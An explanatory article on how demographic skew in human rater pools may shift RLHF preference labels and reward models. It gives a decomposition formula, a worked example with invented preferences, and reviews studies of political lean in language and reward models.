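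Buyers also depend on vendors to use the checks they advertise. Langer describes two surveys that the polling company YouGov ran for the Bible Society in 2024, which seemed to show young British people returning to church. YouGov later found that some of its quality controls had not been switched on, including one for respondents outside the country, and that fraudulent respondents were concentrated in some of the groups the survey emphasized. The Bible Society had no access to those systems and had relied on YouGov's assurances. In a worse case, US prosecutors charged eight people over $10 million of fraudulent survey data. They alleged that senior leaders at one survey company had recruited people they called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents. A buyer of preference labels can guard against both problems by running a few checks of its own, such as asking for birth year twice and video-calling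 a few randomly chosen raters.

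## Estimating how far a skewed pool changes preference data

A developer who knows only that a rater pool has too many Democrats can't work out how the labels would have differed with a representative pool, because that also depends on how differently Democrats and other people judge the answers.

### Composition and within-group selection

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, and divide the population into groups that don't overlap, such as Democrats, Republicans and everyone else. For each group g:

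- p_g is the group's share of the rater pool
- q_g is its share of the population
- s_g is the proportion of the group's raters who prefer A
- r_g is the proportion of the whole group, raters or not, who would prefer A

The proportion of the pool that prefers A is Σ p_g·s_g, where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. For the population it is Σ q_g·r_g. Now imagine a pool with the platform's mix of groups, but in which each group's raters answer like the rest of their group. Its rate would be Σ p_g·r_g. Adding and subtracting this rate splits the difference between the real pool and the population into two parts:

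Σ p_g·s_g − Σ q_g·r_g = (Σ p_g·r_g − Σ q_g·r_g) + (Σ p_g·s_g − Σ p_g·r_g)

Collecting the terms gives

pool rate − population rate = Σ (p_g − q_g)·r_g + Σ p_g·(s_g − r_g).

The sum Σ (p_g − q_g)·r_g is the composition effect, which comes from having the wrong share of each group in the pool. The sum Σ p_g·(s_g − r_g) is within-group selection, which comes from raters who answer differently from the rest of their group. If some raters label more than others, p_g should be the group's share of the labels, not of the raters.

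The skews, p_g − q_g, add up to zero, because one group can be overrepresented only if another is underrepresented. Only differences between groups therefore affect the composition effect, and adding 10 points to every group's preference for A would not change it. With two groups, the effect is the skew multiplied by the gap between their preferences. Among the red-team raters who answered Anthropic's survey, the share with degrees was 31 points above the national figure. If graduates' preference for A were 10 points higher than other people's, that skew would raise A's share by 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 points.

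With three or more groups, the composition effect can't exceed the total variation distance between the makeup of the pool and that of the population, multiplied by the gap between the two groups that disagree most. This limit is useful when a developer knows roughly how far apart the groups could be but has no exact rates.

### The same skew on two questions

Levay and colleagues' 2013 party shares show how much the question matters. The shares in this table are real, but the preferences are invented.

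| | Share of workers | Share of public | Prefer A, contested question | Prefer A, agreed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46.1% | 36.1% | 65% | 90% |
| Republicans | 14.6% | 29.4% | 25% | 88% |
| Everyone else | 39.3% | 34.5% | 48% | 89% |
| Result for workers | | | 52.5% | 89.3% |
| Result for public | | | 47.4% | 89.1% |

On the contested question, the composition effect is

0.100 × 65 − 0.148 × 25 + 0.048 × 48 = 6.5 − 3.7 + 2.3 = 5.1 points.

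The quick upper limit would have been 0.148 × 40 = 5.9 points.

Those 5 points change the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. For the workers and the public, that gives

ln(0.52479 / 0.47521) ≈ +0.10 and ln(0.47375 / 0.52625) ≈ −0.11.

A reward model that matched the workers' labels would score A higher, while one that matched the public's preferences would score B higher.

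On the question the groups agree on, the same pool differs from the public by about 0.25 points. This changes the reward gap from 2.10 to 2.12, which is too small a difference for a developer to notice.

So a skew matters most when the groups disagree and the public is fairly evenly divided. If the public strongly prefers A, even a large composition effect usually leaves A ahead, though it can still change the reward gap. A shift from 89 to 94 percent preferring A, for example, would raise the gap from 2.1 to about 2.8. Most practical requests probably resemble the question the groups agree on, so the average effect over a whole dataset could be small even if the labels on contested topics were badly off. It's therefore better to estimate the effect separately for each topic.

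Training can also magnify a small gap. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard result for a language model trained on a reward model's scores:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is how strongly the developer lets the reward change the model. Suppose the model was equally likely to give A or B before training. If it learned from the workers with β = 1, it would reproduce their split and give A 52.5 percent of the time. With β = 10, it would give A 73 percent of the time, or 26 percent if it had learned from the public instead. Real training is messier because the reward model generalizes from many pairs, but it can still turn a nearly even split among raters into a lopsided one in the model's answers.

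### When the raters aren't typical of their groups

So far the example has assumed that Democrats and Republicans on the platform answer like those elsewhere. Suppose instead that 68 percent of the platform's Democrats prefer A, along with 33 percent of its Republicans and 50 percent of everyone else there. These figures are also invented. Within-group selection adds

0.461 × 3 + 0.146 × 8 + 0.393 × 2 = 3.3 points,

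and the pool now prefers A 55.8 percent of the time.

Weighting the labels to the public's party shares would lower this to 51.5 percent, so A would still win, compared with the public's 47.4 percent. Weighting removes the composition effect, but here it raises the remaining error from 3.3 points to 4.1 because it gives more influence to the Republican raters, who are the least typical of their group. It is realistic to worry that raters are atypical of their groups, since the Sentience Institute's two samples of Americans differed on AI by far more than their measured traits could explain.

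The name "within-group selection" is slightly too narrow for what this sum measures in practice. Raters might differ from the rest of their group because of who joins the platform, or because they have done thousands of comparisons or are following a company's guidelines. To isolate selection, a researcher would have to measure the population's preferences under the same instructions.

Chance can also easily make a small pool closer to or further from the public than its platform is. With an effective size of about 30 raters, the typical random error is 9 points, which is larger than the 5 points in the example.

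### Fairness judgments on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

The estimate depends on how far the groups disagree, which is unknown in most real cases. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement for a task close to preference labeling. They had 1,000 Americans, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, compare pairs of online comments, many of them toxic. The comments in a pair differed mainly in the group they mentioned. In one pair, one comment asks how many Muslims live in a town and the other asks about Lutherans.

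The study used 1,500 pairs of comments that had divided earlier annotators, which should have made group differences easier to detect. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair but not the other. If they thought it would be acceptable, they could say which deletion was easier to justify, or that either was fine. They also guessed what the average American would say. Each person judged 20 pairs, so nobody could dominate the data, and at least ten people judged each pair.

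The differences in people's own opinions were modest. The odds that people with only a high school education would accept unequal treatment were 0.79 times those of graduates. In the paper's table, the odds for people aged 38 or over were 0.85 times those for younger people, but the paper's text gives the opposite direction for this difference. Independents' odds were 0.81 times those of Democrats, and Republicans' were 1.10 times, though the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant.

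About 44 percent of the answers from Mechanical Turk accepted unequal treatment. Near that level, an odds ratio of 0.79 means a gap of about 6 percentage points, roughly 46 percent for graduates and 40 percent for people who finished only high school. Graduates made up 61 percent of the participants and about 33 percent of the public, so by the formula, the education skew would have moved the overall result by about 0.28 × 6 = 1.7 points. Measured against the same benchmark as in the worked example, the party skew would have moved it by only about 0.2 points, even though the participants included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

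The small effect of party may be an underestimate, because Lerner and colleagues combined all the answers that accepted unequal treatment. Someone who would rather delete the comment about Muslims therefore counts as agreeing with someone who would rather delete the one about Lutherans, though a reward model would learn from that difference. The calculation also uses the preferences of platform members, so it can't detect within-group selection.

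The two platforms' pools differed from each other, which shows why a dataset should name its source:

| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Republicans | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| Independents | 21.4% | 31.2% |
| College degree | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 14.8% | 20.6% |

Only experienced people with high approval rates could take part on either platform. Mechanical Turk had about 2.2 Democrats per Republican, compared with three in Levay and colleagues' survey a decade earlier, while Prolific had 3.2. The Mechanical Turk figures are less certain because the researchers accepted only 140 of the first 500 submissions. They merged the two datasets partly because people disagreed at similar rates on both platforms, although two pools with similar disagreement rates can still have different preferences.

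Lerner and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the labels from each group. Because of gaps in the older data they added, these classifiers predicted people's guesses about the average American, not their own opinions. Classifiers trained on Republicans' labels predicted Democrats' labels with 58.0 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 57.7 percent for those trained on Democrats' own labels. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Swapping one party's labels for the other's made almost no difference, though with accuracy this low, the classifiers may not have learned enough to show one.

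Giving each group's classifier an equal vote, instead of training one classifier on everybody's labels, significantly improved accuracy for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party, and significantly reduced it for none. But the improvement may have come from combining several classifiers, which usually improves accuracy anyway, rather than from weighting the groups equally. A fairer comparison would have used several classifiers trained on random subsets of the labels.

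### Training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings

A more direct test is to train the same language model on different groups' judgments. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans on Prolific to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five responses from the same collection for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Conservatives rated the responses about 27 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. Given the type of regression, that figure is probably a difference in odds.

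The researchers then trained seven models separately on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using the same number from each group. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness. Toxicity did not differ significantly.

Replacing every conservative rater with a liberal one is a far bigger change than any platform's skew. If the effect is proportional to the share of raters replaced, which the experiment didn't test, a 15-point skew would make less than 1 point of difference. Technical choices were at least as important. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes/no choice changed toxicity by 4.4 points, and keeping every rating instead of taking the majority vote changed it by 8.4.

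Differences in values may not fully explain the result. Liberals agreed with one another slightly more than conservatives did, at least about toxicity, and more consistent ratings can train a model more effectively whatever values they express. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also produced the final scores. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its scoring of emotional awareness could be closer to how liberals would judge it. The scores measured emotional awareness rather than political opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would have taken different positions on abortion or taxes.

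### Models that moved toward liberal Americans

The best-known evidence on political opinions comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, it compared the probability each model gave each answer with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose that answer.

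Their measure takes account of the order of the answers. If a question has N possible answers, the similarity between a model and a group is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer down is one step away, so its score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always gives the opposite extreme scores 0. The researchers averaged the scores over all the questions.

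| Model | Conservatives | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci, before tuning | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| AI21 j1-grande, before tuning | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

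OpenAI's original model was about equally close in its answers to liberals and conservatives, and closer to poorer people than to richer ones. After tuning on human feedback, text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals and to people with high incomes. It also matched nearly everyone less well, because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, while people in every group were divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Strong training on a reward model can produce this kind of exaggeration.

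Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's tuned models resembled groups common among the InstructGPT raters, such as young people with degrees. But they warned that this doesn't prove the raters caused the resemblance, because OpenAI hadn't published who labeled the data for its commercial models.

The match between the model and its raters is weaker than it sounds. The InstructGPT survey has no results on ideology or income, so it can't show whether the raters were liberal or rich, like the people the model resembles. Most of the 19 raters who answered also weren't American, and it isn't obvious why graduates in the Philippines and Bangladesh would make a model sound like a wealthy American liberal.

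The results for older people also fit the explanation poorly. Almost none of the InstructGPT raters were old, and the tuned models were unlike Americans aged 65 or over. But the models without any tuning on human feedback were unlike them too, so the gap existed before any rater compared answers.

Santurkar and colleagues judged that AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones. It moved slightly from conservatives toward liberals but remained closer to people with low incomes, so tuning on human feedback doesn't inevitably produce the pattern that OpenAI's models showed. Some of OpenAI's tuning also used example answers instead of comparisons, so preference labels may not have caused all of the change in its models.

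A later study of reward models, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found almost the opposite pattern. It put 493 of the same survey questions to seven publicly available reward models, scored each possible answer, and converted the scores into percentages. The models were closest to Southerners and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups by similarity was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

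The measure may cause part of this conflict. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers will look most like groups whose answers are spread evenly, whatever those groups believe. That could help explain why both untuned language models and some reward models resemble people with less education or lower incomes. Still, Santurkar and colleagues' result isn't proof that highly educated raters make models sound highly educated without an explanation of why Elle's reward models don't show this.

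### A political lean without political labels

Reward models can lean left for reasons other than their raters' politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, then had reward models score each statement. Three existing reward models, trained on public preference datasets, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

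The raters may not be the cause of this, because reward models can lean left without being trained on preference labels. The researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of base model. They used no preference labels and removed the small amount of political material they found in the collections. The new models still favored the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

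Fulay and colleagues tested whether writing style caused the reward models' left lean. If false statements used the word "not" more often, for instance, a reward model might learn to penalize the word, and right-leaning statements might also use it more. They trained a very simple model on only short sequences of words. Its results resembled those of the larger models for one of the four collections but not for the others, so style probably explains only part of the lean.

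The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favored the left on renewable energy but the right on taxes. A rater pool with too many Democrats wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though it might if its members were economically conservative.

The cause remains unknown. The reward models may have learned from their original training text that certain political positions tend to appear alongside factual statements. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively, since it was itself trained with human feedback. The experiment shows that a developer can't infer raters' politics from a reward model's lean, but it doesn't measure how much of the lean in the three existing models came from their raters, because different reward models' scores aren't on the same scale.

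### Pretraining, example answers and company policy

A language model learns from far more text in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word, than from preference labels. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it could inherit opinions from the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models on identical preference data but starting from different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. Two existing reward models that a single developer had trained on the same preferences showed the same contrast. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

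More labels reduced the difference. In the researchers' own training runs, about 100,000 comparisons were roughly enough to close the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original model. Anthropic's early dataset had about 160,000 comparisons, so the starting model could well influence a reward model trained on a dataset that size. However, these experiments measured values such as achievement and friendship, not positions on political issues.

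*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in models' training data and the positions the models expressed on eight policy issues. Eight issues is a small sample, and the researchers didn't change the training text to see whether the models' positions would change.

Other evidence suggests that the lean appears during post-training, the stage that includes example answers, preference labels and other tuning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models before and after this stage. Before post-training, six of the seven models were nearly neutral about China. Qwen's log-odds score was −0.15, not significantly different from neutral, even though it had learned mainly from Chinese text. After Alibaba's post-training, the score was +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The seventh model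 didn't fit the pattern, possibly because its developer had already mixed in some instruction data.

These findings may be compatible, since a model could get its general values from pretraining and its position on a sensitive national issue from its developer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) supports a mixed account. It follows Olmo-3-7B through its public versions and attributes much of the "deep" bias to pretraining, while "shallow" bias keeps growing at each later stage. The overall proportion of biased results rose from 35.8 percent after training on example answers to 46.2 percent after training on preferences and 51.5 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

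Besides collecting raters' choices, a company doing post-training decides which example answers to train on, which subjects the model should avoid, and what instructions raters follow. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the example answers largely set a model's values, and that widely used preference datasets then barely change them. Preference training changed a model's values substantially only when the researchers used artificial data whose chosen and rejected answers expressed clearly different values.

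That result fits the worked example. If the two answers in a typical pair express similar values, Democrats and Republicans have little reason to choose differently, and a party skew in the pool has little effect on the preference data. The result also means the people who write example answers may deserve more attention than the people who compare answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors did both jobs.

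Researchers can mistake the effects of labeling instructions for the effects of raters' own traits, as may have happened with OpenAI's request for humility, but none of these experiments varied the instructions. If a company tells raters to reject any answer that stereotypes immigrants, raters who follow the rule will choose the same answers whether they are conservative or liberal, and the model may end up sounding more liberal than either group.

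### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much of a model's lean comes from its raters, researchers would need to change one possible cause at a time:

1. Write a fixed set of prompts, some political and some ordinary, with two answers to each, so that everyone judges the same material.
2. Recruit one pool from a crowdsourcing platform and another from a probability sample, and ask everyone about party, religion, age and education.
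3. In each pool, randomly give half the raters loose instructions and the other half a company's detailed guidelines.
4. Train reward models on each of the four resulting sets of labels, starting from at least two different base models.
5. Use the reward models to train language models, with and without the company's own example answers and rules.
6. Compare the finished models' answers to political questions that weren't used in training.

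This would produce 16 kinds of model, or 80 models if the researchers repeated each training run five times to allow for chance. If the models' politics varied mainly with the base model, pretraining would be the likely cause. If their politics varied with the guidelines or the example answers, the likely cause would be the company's choices. Only a difference between models trained on ratings from the two rater pools would be evidence of an effect from the platform.

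The researchers could then use the formula to estimate how much of that difference came from the mix of groups, by weighting the platform's labels to match the probability sample on party and other traits. The rest would come from within-group selection, assuming the people who agreed to join the probability sample were typical of their groups.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5.1-point difference on one pair of answers, the researchers would need about 1,500 raters in each pool. That is far more than the early labeling projects had. Asking each rater about several pairs on the same subject would help, but only to a limited extent, because a person who prefers the liberal answer once will probably prefer it again.

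Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Christian and colleagues changed the base model while holding the preference data constant. Ali and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the raters by training the same seven models on judgments from liberals and conservatives. But all their raters came from Prolific, they didn't compare instructions, and they measured toxicity and emotional awareness instead of political opinions. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly used models anyone can download, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

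A developer whose labels include rater codes and party can run a small test of the effect of party skew without recruiting anyone. It can train one reward model on the labels as they are and another on the same labels weighted to match the public's party shares, then compare their scores on contested prompts. Training each version several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. If weighting changes the scores no more than chance does, the party mix probably isn't affecting them, although the raters could still differ from other members of their parties.
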